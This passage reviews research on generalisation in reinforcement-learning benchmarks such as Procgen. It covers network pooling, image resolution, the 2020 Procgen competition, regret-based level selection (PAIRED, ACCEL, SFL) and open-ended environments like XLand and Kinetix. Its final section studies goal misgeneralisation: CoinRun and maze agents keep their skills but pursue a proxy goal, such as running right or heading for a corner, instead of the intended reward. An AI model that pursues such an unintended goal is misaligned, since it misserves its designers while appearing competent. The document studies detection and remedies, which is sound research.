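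The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA network in the study, and had 35% fewer weights. These runs used 200 easy levels and 25 million steps. At twice the normal width, the two networks had similar scores on training levels, so the improvement came mainly from a smaller gap between training and new scores. In hard mode, with 1,000 levels and 100 million steps, Impoola did better on both training and new levels. It also did better with unlimited levels, so pooling improves learning as well as generalisation.

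Trumpp and colleagues think that pooling helps mainly because it makes the network less sensitive to where things are on the screen. With a flattened grid, the network uses different weights for a fish in the top left corner than for the same fish in the bottom right, so it has to learn about each position separately. To test this, they shifted all the characters in BigFish images by the same distance. IMPALA's action probabilities changed substantially, while Impoola's changed less. Pooling also helped most in games where the player moves around the screen. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the camera follows the player, IMPALA did better early in training, though this advantage faded in hard mode.

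An agent can still play after its network averages each feature across positions, because the filters have already combined information from large parts of the image. A feature can therefore represent something like "enemy just ahead". The filters can also use the edges of the image to encode roughly where an object is.

A second possible explanation is that removing the oversized layer makes the rest of the network easier to train. During training, the share of nearly inactive units in one early layer rose in IMPALA and fell in Impoola. Pooling changes both the network's sensitivity to position and its number of weights, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

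### Sharper images

Procgen's standard images are so small that it can be hard to tell which way the player's fish is facing in BigFish. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) built Procgen-HD, which draws the same levels at other sizes without showing more of the map. They tested images from 48 to 112 pixels across, again with 200 easy levels, 25 million steps and five runs per game.

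Impoola's scores on new levels rose steadily with resolution. Its best interquartile mean was 0.674, at 112 pixels with a network four times the normal width. This was about 18% higher than a narrower Impoola network achieved at the standard 64 pixels. IMPALA's best was 0.527, at 80 pixels, and its scores fell at higher resolutions. An image 112 pixels across produces a 14-by-14 grid, which triples the weights in IMPALA's flattened layer, while Impoola's pooled layer stays the same size.

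Most agents scored around 0.9 on their training levels at every resolution, so nearly all of the improvement came from a smaller gap between training and unseen levels. In the widest Impoola network, this gap fell from about 0.30 at 48 pixels to 0.23 at 112. Harder levels left more room for improvement in training, and sharper images helped both networks on those levels. The gains were smaller with unlimited easy levels.

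Some of the largest gains were in Dodgeball and StarPilot, where the agent has to track small moving objects. In StarPilot, Trumpp and colleagues measured which pixels most affected the agent's choice of action. As resolution rose, Impoola's decisions depended on a smaller share of the image, mainly the player's ship, nearby enemies and their shots, while IMPALA's still depended on pixels across the scene. Agents also improved in Maze and Heist, so they may do badly in those games partly because they can't see distant walls and keys clearly, and not only because they are unsure of the route.

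Without pooling, reducing the output of IMPALA's flattened layer from 256 units to 50 lowered its training scores but raised its scores on new levels. Adding another block of filters, which shrinks the grid, helped even more. These results suggest that some of Impoola's advantage comes from forcing the image through a bottleneck, which would also limit how much detail the network can memorise.

Training on 112-pixel images takes about 2.7 times as long as training on 64-pixel images. The whole study used more than 20,000 GPU-hours.

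### The 2020 competition

Researchers usually develop a method on the same 16 games they use to report its results. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition at the NeurIPS 2020 machine-learning conference whose organisers tried to prevent this by adding four games that entrants never saw. Teams submitted their training code, and the organisers used it to train a new agent on each game. Because an agent could practise a hidden game before being tested on it, the competition tested whether a training method worked on unfamiliar games, not whether a trained agent could switch from one game to another.

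Each agent had 8 million steps and two hours on one graphics processor. In the generalisation track, it trained on 200 levels per game and was tested on 1,000 randomly drawn levels. A second track did not limit the number of training levels. The ten finalists had three attempts in each track and only the best counted, so their scores somewhat overstate their typical performance. The table shows mean normalised returns over all 20 games for selected entries.

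| Entry | Starting method | 200 training levels | Unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI (1st in generalisation) | PPG | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL (2nd) | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Gamma (5th) | PPG | 0.490 | 0.723 |
| Joao Schapke (8th) | P3O, a relative of PPO | 0.445 | 0.734 |
| Organisers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

TRI won both tracks with a single-network version of PPG, randomly shifting images during the auxiliary phase and rescaling the rewards. According to the report's text, the top two teams in generalisation both used PPG, but according to its results table and MSRL's own description, second-placed MSRL used PPO. MSRL's main additions were a weight penalty and a careful search for good training settings. With these, plain PPO scored more than twice as much as the organisers' version, so a new method can look impressive simply because its PPO baseline is badly tuned. MSRL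 found no benefit from data augmentation, batch normalisation or dropout, although augmentation and batch normalisation had helped in CoinRun, and TRI used augmentation successfully.

The rankings also show that learning quickly and generalising from few levels are different abilities. Schapke's entry came second with unlimited levels but eighth with 200, while MSRL rose from seventh to second.

Gamma's agents got stuck when they always took their most probable action, a problem Keshari later suspected in some Procgen agents. Sampling actions from the unaltered probabilities made Gamma's agents act too randomly and die early. The team then sharpened the probabilities before sampling, and its scores improved in every game.

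### Results from 2025 and 2026

Among the results described here, Impoola's 0.674 at 112 pixels is the highest recent score on new levels under Procgen's standard easy protocol. The fairest comparison is with IMPALA's 0.527 in the same study, with the same training method and number of steps. TRI's 0.608 in the competition isn't directly comparable, because it is a mean over 20 games after 8 million steps and counts only the best of three attempts. IDAAC's 164% isn't either, because it is relative to one particular set of PPO runs.

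Some recent Procgen results don't measure generalisation. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains agents for 25 million steps on 100 easy and 100 hard levels of each game and reports their returns on those same 200 levels.

Most of these methods build on PPO. In Trumpp and colleagues' 2025 experiments, DQN scored much lower than PPO, though pooling improved both. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive Procgen results with a more stable relative of DQN. One problem it addresses is a feedback loop in which a reward for an action in one state also raises the agent's estimate of that action's value in similar states, and those inflated estimates then raise the original estimate further.

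The pooling and resolution experiments used only PPO and DQN, so they don't show whether a better network would add to the gains from PPG or IDAAC. The two kinds of improvement might overlap, since pooling and IDAAC's training both limit how much the policy can depend on details of a particular level.

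## Does it help to choose which levels an agent trains on?

Besides changing how an agent learns from its levels, as the methods in the previous section do, researchers can change which levels it plays. Most Procgen experiments use uniform sampling, in which every training level is equally likely to come up in the next episode. Choosing levels more deliberately has raised scores on new levels in many games, sometimes by a factor of two or more. But the gain varies a lot between games, and in some environments well-known selection methods have done no better than random choice.

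Uniform sampling is inefficient because many of the sampled levels contribute little to learning, as *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) notes. An agent that always finishes a level has almost nothing left to learn from it. An agent that never finishes a level may get the same reward whatever it does, so PPO has no basis for favouring its better actions over its worse ones. If an agent has mastered 60% of the levels and has no chance on another 25%, only 15% of its episodes teach it much. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* argues that the more kinds of level a generator can produce, the less likely a random draw is to be useful. Random levels can still provide an implicit curriculum, but the mix of levels doesn't change as the agent improves.

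### Replaying levels with large prediction errors

*Prioritized Level Replay* changes only the order in which the agent plays its training levels. It must be able to reload a level from its seed, but it needs no other control over the generator. Each episode starts with either a level the agent has never played or a replay of an earlier one. With a fixed training set, the chance of a replay equals the share of levels the agent has already seen, so it is 25% after 50 of 200 levels and 100% once the agent has seen them all.

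To decide which level to replay, the algorithm scores each one by how badly the network predicted its rewards. If V(s) is the predicted value of state *s*, the error at step *t* is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The score of level *i* comes from the latest episode on it, which lasted *T* steps:

S_i = (1/T) Σ_t | Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k |.

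The setting λ determines how much later errors count. The absolute value stops good and bad surprises from cancelling out. Levels the agent has mastered and levels where it always fails should both get low scores, because their outcomes are predictable. Levels the agent has only begun to solve should produce larger errors.

The algorithm then sorts the levels by score and turns their ranks into probabilities:

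P_S(i) = (1/rank_i)^{1/β} / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^{1/β}.

A smaller β concentrates practice on the top-ranked levels. However, a score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level, and the agent has changed since. A second set of probabilities therefore favours levels with old scores. If the agent has played *c* episodes and last saw level *i* in episode C_i, then

P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j).

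The final probability is (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C, where ρ sets the weight of the staleness term. Here is an example with three levels, β = 1 and ρ = 0.1:

| Level | Score | Rank | P_S | Episodes since last played | P_C | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 54.5% | 1 | 5% | 49.6% |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 27.3% | 3 | 15% | 26.0% |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 18.2% | 16 | 80% | 24.4% |

Level C has a much lower score than B, but it comes up nearly as often because its score is old. The Procgen experiments used β = 0.1, which is far more selective. Level A would then get 99.9% of P_S and a final probability of about 90%. C would come up 8% of the time and B 1.6%. In practice, the algorithm mostly replays the level with the highest score and revisits the others because of the staleness term. Both terms were necessary for the gains on Procgen.

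With 200 easy levels and ten runs per game, agents trained with level replay scored 28% higher on new levels than those trained with uniform sampling, averaged over the 16 games. The improvement was statistically significant in ten games. In hard mode, the average gain was 35%. Training scores also rose, and the gap between scores on training levels and new levels shrank. On new levels, the score rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish and from 4.2 to 6.8 in Leaper. It stayed at 5.5 in Maze and barely changed in Heist, which makes sense if agents fail in those two games mainly because they are unsure of the route.

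Level replay didn't help PPG, but it can complement other methods. Combined with UCB-DrAC, it scored 76% higher than uniform sampling, while each method alone gained about 30%. In Dodgeball, the combination scored 10.3, compared with 1.8 for level replay alone and 5.1 for UCB-DrAC alone.

### Letting an adversary build the levels

Level replay can only pick from levels that the generator produces. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an algorithm should also design levels. In unsupervised environment design, a developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and the algorithm sets them in response to the agent's performance.

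If a level-building network, the adversary, is rewarded whenever the agent does badly, its surest strategy is to build impossible levels. In the maze experiments, such an adversary built mazes with unreachable goals. Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem with a simulated hopping robot whose joints the adversary could push on. When they removed the limits on the adversary's strength, the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

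Their alternative, PAIRED, adds a second agent. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each try the maze several times. The protagonist is the agent the researchers actually want to train. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, meaning how far its return falls short of the best achievable one:

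regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return).

The antagonist trains to increase this difference and the protagonist to reduce it. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The adversary gets 0 if the goal is walled off, because neither agent can reach it, and 0 for an empty room that both agents always solve. But if the antagonist solves a maze at least once and the protagonist solves it a quarter of the time, the adversary gets 0.75.

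If the reward is higher for faster solutions, the antagonist scores higher on easier mazes. The adversary then does best by building the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes to keep getting a reward.

Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts, while agents trained against the purely hostile adversary solved it in 10% and agents trained on random obstacles never did. PAIRED agents solved another, called Maze, in 18% of attempts, and the other two groups never solved it. These figures are rough because they come from five training runs with ten attempts each. All three methods did fairly well on easier layouts.

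### What minimax regret guarantees

Let U_θ(π) be the return of policy π on level θ. A minimax-regret policy is one that achieves

min_π max_θ [ max_π′ U_θ(π′) − U_θ(π) ].

This policy keeps the largest regret on any level as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's protagonist has such a policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The adversary and antagonist must also be unable to do better by changing their strategies together.

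A second theorem explains why this is desirable. Suppose failure earns 0 and success earns between 0.6 and 1, depending on speed. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level then never has a regret above 0.4, while one that fails on any solvable level has a regret of at least 0.6 there. Minimising the worst regret will therefore select a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, if one exists. A policy trained for the best average return could instead fail on a few rare levels. Some agents learn the wrong goal for this reason, and researchers have tried regret-based training as a remedy.

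The theorem requires the rewards for success and failure to be clearly separated. If a slow success earned only 0.3, a policy that always succeeds could have a regret of 0.7, while one that fails on a level that can only be solved slowly might have a regret of only 0.3. The theorem also requires a single policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, which may not exist when two levels look the same to the agent but require different irreversible moves. The guarantee covers only the levels that the free parameters can describe.

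The most doubtful assumption is that training reaches an equilibrium, because agents that train against each other may never settle into one. PAIRED also estimates regret by comparing the protagonist with another learner, the antagonist, rather than with perfect play. If neither agent can solve a hard maze, the estimated regret is zero even when the true regret is large. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* reports that in a car-racing game, PAIRED often drifted towards simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

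*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives level replay a similar guarantee. In the robust version, the agent plays new random levels only so that the algorithm can score them, and learns only from levels chosen for replay. At equilibrium, its policy is also minimax-regret, provided the scores measure regret accurately.

### Small edits to useful levels

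Training an adversary is difficult because it places dozens of objects before getting any feedback on the level. Random search avoids this problem but starts from scratch with every level. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which combines replay with small random changes to the replayed levels.

In the maze experiments, ACCEL starts with empty rooms. After the agent trains on a level from the store, the algorithm edits that level by adding or removing a few blocks or moving the goal. The agent then tries the edited version without learning from it, and the algorithm keeps the new level only if its estimated regret is high. Over many rounds, the rooms turn into complicated mazes. The approach assumes that regret changes smoothly, so a small edit to a useful level usually gives another useful level. A single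 block can close the only route to the goal, but such a level should have low estimated regret, and the algorithm should then discard it.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the agents on 51-by-51 mazes, far larger than any they had trained on. ACCEL agents solved 53% of them and level-replay agents 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that works in mazes of any size if the walls are all connected, but can fail when they aren't.

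ACCEL also did well with a simulated two-legged walker on ground with stumps, pits and stairs. Its normalised score was close to 75% of the maximum, almost three times that of level replay. But on a separate set of extremely difficult courses, it succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 1% for level replay. Starting from simple levels mattered more for the walker than in the mazes, which could limit the method because some environments have no obvious simple starting point. In hide-and-seek, for example, an easy level may need a more complicated layout than a hard one.

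### Regret estimates and learnability

Robust level replay and ACCEL estimate regret, because nobody knows the best possible return on each level. One estimate, positive value loss, resembles the original level-replay score but counts only the cases where the agent did better than predicted. Another, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the highest return the agent has obtained on the level and subtracts the value it now predicts.

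In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these estimates in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot uses distance sensors to find its way to a goal. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. When the only reward is for reaching the goal, the regret on a solvable level is roughly 1 − *p*, where *p* is the agent's success rate, so a good estimate should fall as *p* rises. Maximum Monte Carlo instead rose slightly with *p*. Positive value loss was somewhat better at finding levels that the agent solved only sometimes, but it was so noisy that many levels the agent had mastered also got high scores.

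The agent therefore spent much of its time on levels it could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect it predicted value badly because it saw so little of its surroundings. The analysis used one trained agent in one environment, so the estimates may work better in games where the agent sees everything.

They instead score each level by its learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), a measure from earlier work on curricula. Here *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − *p* is the room for improvement.

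| Success rate *p* | Regret if solvable, 1 − *p* | Learnability, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Levels with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same learnability, although the agent's regret is nine times higher on the first. An impossible level always has a learnability of zero, so the algorithm can reject it without having to identify it as impossible. A solvable level that is still too hard for the agent also gets zero, so the algorithm won't pick it until the agent has improved by training on other levels.

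The resulting method is called sampling for learnability (SFL). At its default settings, the current agent tries 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each, and the algorithm keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 training updates, half of the levels come from this set and half are new random ones. Then the algorithm selects again. Each selection takes 10 million steps, which is practical in a simulator that runs thousands of copies on a graphics processor but could take too long in a slow one. The measure requires each attempt to count as a success or a failure, and Rutherford and colleagues restrict the method to games without randomness in their rules. For other games, they suggest using the variance in the rewards from repeated attempts at a level.

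### XLand

In mazes and walking courses, the setting varies but the task stays much the same. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) introduced XLand, a three-dimensional world in which the goals vary too. Each task combines a generated landscape, a goal for each player, and up to two other players with their own behaviour. Goals consist of simple conditions, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow cube", joined by "and", "or" and "not". If one player's goal is to see its opponent and the other's is to stay out of sight, the task is a game of hide-and-seek.

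Stooke and colleagues estimate that a 9-by-9 landscape has more than 10^16 possible layouts and that there are more than 10^37 two-player games. But many of these layouts and games require similar skills. The controls and physics never change, and the movable objects come in only four shapes and three colours.

Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents on tasks that changed as the agents improved, and each new generation learned partly from the previous one. They found that reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks didn't produce a generally capable agent and that adapting the tasks was particularly important. The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games.

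The researchers then tested the agent on 1,678 combinations of landscape and game, each with seven different sets of other players, and on 42 tasks designed by people. Without further training, the agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve. It did well at versions of hide-and-seek, tag and capture the flag, none of which it had trained on. When it didn't know how to reach a goal, it often moved objects around until the goal was satisfied, then stopped.

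An agent can earn some reward without doing a task well, because it is rewarded at every step on which its goal is satisfied, and an episode lasts 900 steps. The main scores compared the agent with the best mixture of other trained agents, so they don't measure how close it came to perfect play. Training the agent on a single new task for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes, often improved its performance drastically. Agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps often failed completely. So the agent had already learned something useful about tasks that it couldn't yet do well.

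DeepMind's 2023 adaptive agent plays an unfamiliar XLand task several times and remembers its earlier attempts. Its improvement between attempts measures how fast it adapts, whereas the 2021 tests measured what an agent could do on a first attempt. Goldie and colleagues cite the agent as an example of large-scale meta-learning, in which an agent practises picking up new tasks quickly.

### Kinetix

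XLand's code isn't public, but *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) provides an open alternative that generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters, and it always has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Within these rules, a level can be a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that has to jump a gap. Because the generator has so few constraints, the levels it produces are mostly useless. Matthews and colleagues discard those that are solved when the agent does nothing, but they have no practical way to identify all the impossible ones in advance, so they use SFL to choose among the rest.

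Agents trained for 5 billion steps on random levels were tested on 74 levels designed by people. Without further training, they solved most of the small test levels and a smaller share of the medium ones. Progress on the large ones was slow and uneven, partly because large random levels are more often impossible to solve. The generator could produce any of the test levels, but a random draw would hardly ever produce a working car or robot. The test is therefore harder than playing new random levels, though the goal and physics are the same as in training.

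In another test, Matthews and colleagues placed the goal out of reach above a machine the agent had never controlled before, and measured whether the agent moved the machine underneath the goal. The agent did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven craft, slightly less well with a snake, and less reliably still with 2,000 randomly generated machines.

A little skill on a new level can make further training much more effective. In one level, a car has to reverse away from the goal to gain enough speed for a jump. An agent trained only on this level never succeeded in a billion steps. The general agent succeeded about 5% of the time at first, which gave it enough rewarded attempts to learn from, and it soon solved the level reliably. Matthews and colleagues saw this on only 2 of the 74 levels. Training the general agent further usually worked better than training a new one from scratch,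 but on one level with large obstacles it learned more slowly.

### How often does selection beat random levels?

In preliminary experiments on Kinetix, neither level replay nor ACCEL did better than training on random levels. Rutherford and colleagues found that when several robots had to navigate JaxNav together, the earlier selection methods didn't beat random levels either, but SFL did. With a single robot, every method, including random sampling, had about the same average success rate. In a standard set of small mazes, most methods also scored about the same on levels designed by people.

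SFL's advantage was clearer on difficult levels. Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels, then retested each agent on the ones where it did worst. In both the single-robot task and the small mazes, SFL agents did better on their worst levels than the other agents did on theirs. An average over all levels can hide this difference, because most random levels are easy enough for every agent. In the single-robot task, an agent trained with the true regret on solvable levels did about as well as SFL, which suggests that the theory behind regret is sound and the problem is in how regret is estimated.

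The measured benefit of choosing levels also depends on the quality of the random baseline. The 2020 Procgen competition showed that careful tuning could more than double PPO's score, a larger gain than level replay's 28%. Dennis and colleagues tuned the shared settings equally for each method, which makes their comparison fairer. But in their maze experiments, as in ACCEL's, the baseline agent trained in rooms with randomly scattered blocks, while many of the test levels had long corridors. Neither study included an agent trained on randomly generated mazes with corridors, which would help separate the benefit of adapting levels to the learner from the benefit of having better levels.

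Recent work has mostly tried to improve the scores. *TRACED* (2025) introduces a revised regret estimate, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because of Rutherford and colleagues' results. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) return to a level-building adversary. They give it more frequent feedback as it builds and use a new regret estimate that identifies hard levels better. The combined method consistently beat earlier ones in their tests, especially in larger environments.

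Similar ideas now influence how developers choose problems for language models. Goldie and colleagues built a generator of machine-learning research tasks that can work with an automatic curriculum, though they drew tasks at random in their experiments.

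## What goal does an agent learn when part of the environment never varies?

Any method of selecting levels can only correct mistakes that show up on some of them. In ordinary CoinRun the coin always lies at the far right, so an agent that looks for the coin and an agent that simply runs right earn the same reward, and training can produce either one. When researchers moved the coin, they found their agents had mostly learned to run right. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers meant to reward.

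### Moving the coin and the cheese

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, about ten times as many as Procgen agents need to score as well on new levels as on training levels. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin, sometimes running into it by accident and often missing it and carrying on to the end.

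An agent that falls into a pit and an agent that runs past the coin both get zero, so an average score would hide what went wrong. Koch and colleagues therefore counted two kinds of failure separately: dying or getting stuck, which meant the agent lacked the skill, and reaching the end without the coin, which meant it had the skill but the wrong goal. They also trained agents with the coin in a random place on 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. The second kind of failure became rarer as this share rose. At 2% it was only about a third as common as at 0%, judging from their plot, since they don't state exact figures.

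The same thing happened in a version of Procgen's Maze where the cheese always lay in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still found its way through the new maze to the top right corner.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, about 100 million training levels and ten runs. These agents also ran past the coin. When the researchers made the coin invisible, the agents' rewards hardly changed, so they must have collected coins only by bumping into them by chance. In the recordings on the project's *coinrun videos* page, the agent avoids the monsters, reaches the end and stays there until time runs out.

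An agent can often collect the coin in *CoinRun* without pursuing it. In a follow-up study, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, while a script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.5%. With so many test levels, the difference of 3.6 points isn't sampling noise, but Armstrong and colleagues think it may come entirely from the agent avoiding monsters and pits. In one of their examples, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin is in plain view behind the agent.

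### Why more levels don't help

Adding levels does stop agents from memorising particular ones, but the rule "the coin is at the end" never meets a level that contradicts it. Let R be a reward for reaching the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the end. If the two always coincide in training, then

V^R(π; θ) = V^R′(π; θ)

for every policy π and every training level θ, where V is the average return. Training adjusts the network using only these returns, so rewarding the coin is the same as rewarding the end of the level. That is as true of 100 million levels as of a hundred. The usual test on held-out seeds doesn't expose the problem either. Those levels also have the coin at the end, so an agent with the wrong goal gets full marks and its generalisation gap is close to zero.

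When part of the environment never varies, the goal an agent learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the kinds of rule that its network and training method tend to pick up first. Koch and colleagues suggest that agents favour goals that are simpler than the intended one, easier to predict, or rewarded more often along the way. It's hard to predict from this which goal a particular agent will learn. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They then trained most of these agents on a second object, and the agents often kept their preferences from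 the first stage.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal matches the reward only imperfectly in training. In another of Koch and colleagues' games, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, though half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

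### A goal or just a habit?

The CoinRun agent may have learned only a habit of moving right, which is arguably too simple to call a goal. An experiment by Koch and colleagues supports this view. They let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. If its goal had been to reach the wall, it should have stopped there or come back, but it kept going right in all 114 cases. The part of the network that predicts reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to them. The network's predictions therefore favoured the area near the wall while its actions favoured moving right, and neither favoured the coin.

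The objection is weaker for the mazes. To reach the top right corner of an unfamiliar maze, an agent may have to go left and down for a while, which a habit of moving in one direction can't explain. Brown and Young's agents had no favoured location at all, since every episode had a new maze. The researchers tested them on 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a score *s* for each agent, so that

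P(agent picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs were used to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair, and 90% of these predictions were correct. Training did not require such consistency, but a fairly simple tendency could explain it, such as approaching whatever looks most like the old target.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that parts of one maze agent's network tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in those parts with activity copied from mazes where the cheese was elsewhere, to see whether they could steer the agent to that place. Steering was harder the further the place was from the route to the top right corner. When the copied activity came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually still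 headed for the top right. Its behaviour looks more like the result of two competing influences, the cheese and the corner, than of a single goal.

Koch and colleagues try to settle the matter with a formal definition that compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it follows a fixed rule from what is in front of it to its next move. In a simple grid, a path to the goal's old location was rated goal-directed with a probability above 99.9%, while a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route got 7%. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the CoinRun agent might not count as goal-directed, because "run right and jump when something is in the way" is a fixed rule of the kind the second explanation allows. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify how low the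 reward must be to count as a failure.

Shah and colleagues use a weaker definition. The agent's behaviour only has to be consistent with pursuing the wrong goal, whatever happens inside the network, and the agent must be capable of the intended task, meaning that it would perform the task after a little further training. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour. The CoinRun evidence seems to support no stronger claim, and "moves right while avoiding hazards" is probably the best description of the agent. The failure is still real, because a designer who wanted the agent to collect coins gets one that skilfully runs past them.

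### Varying the feature

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. So the training levels need to include enough cases where running to the end doesn't earn the reward, but they don't need to cover every coin position the agent will meet.

To learn the intended goal, agents need some levels that distinguish it from the wrong one, and the share they need varies between games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games in which they could set this share. With levels drawn at random, agents needed about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third.

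The researchers also prove why a small share may not be enough. Suppose cheese is worth 1 and lies away from the corner in 1% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. In general, if a share α of the levels separates the two goals and returns lie between 0 and 1, then

V^R(corner policy) ≥ V^R(best policy) − α.

Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible return. If it stops within ε of that return, and α is no larger than ε, the resulting policy can have the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this is possible.

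To use this remedy, a designer must know which feature to vary, and that is often much less obvious than a coin that never moves. Shah and colleagues describe a grid game in which an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training episodes. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed them all and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem, but a designer would have thought of this only after realising that short episodes nearly always contain monsters.

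### Detecting the ambiguity

Another approach is for the agent to detect when the reward has more than one possible meaning and ask a person which is right. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to people where the models disagree. They warn that this could be too cautious if it requires unanimous agreement. It could also miss the ambiguity, because CoinRun agents with the same biases might all run right and never disagree.

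Armstrong and colleagues' method, ACE, searches for reward functions that fit the training data but differ on new levels. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving rewards. ACE compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to reaching the end of the level and getting the coin. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.4% of test levels. After a person chose the coin reward by looking at one typical image for each candidate, further training raised this to 71.7%.

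That is 16 points above the move-right script, compared with 3.6 for the standard agent, though ACE's agent still misses more than a quarter of the coins. The comparison also slightly favours ACE, because its agent trained on levels with moved coins and the standard agent didn't. ACE doesn't need anyone to name the feature in advance, but it needs examples of the new situation before the agent has to perform in it. The better result also needs a person who can recognise the right goal from a picture. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check or build on.

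### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using the regret-based level selection described in the previous section. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't. The selection method should therefore find the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere and keep replaying them until the agent goes for the cheese. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best on any mix of levels from the same environment. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level and that the selection method always finds the levels with the highest regret.

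Choosing levels by regret worked well, but not in every case. In the game with cheese in the corner, random sampling succeeded only when at least about 10% of levels separated the goals, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The best combination was ACCEL, which edits useful levels, with exact regret calculated by a program that solves each level. It worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

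Exact regret is unavailable in most games, though. In the game of keys and chests, ACCEL with a practical estimate of regret did worse than random sampling. The estimate relies on the highest return the agent has obtained on a level. In levels with few chests, the agent rarely happened to get a high return, so the estimated regret was small.

This remedy requires a generator that can produce levels exposing the wrong goal and a reward that is correct on them, but nobody has to know in advance what the wrong goal is or which levels expose it. When none of the original levels distinguished the goals, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create levels that did. In ordinary CoinRun, replaying levels would not help, because every seed places the coin at the end of the level.

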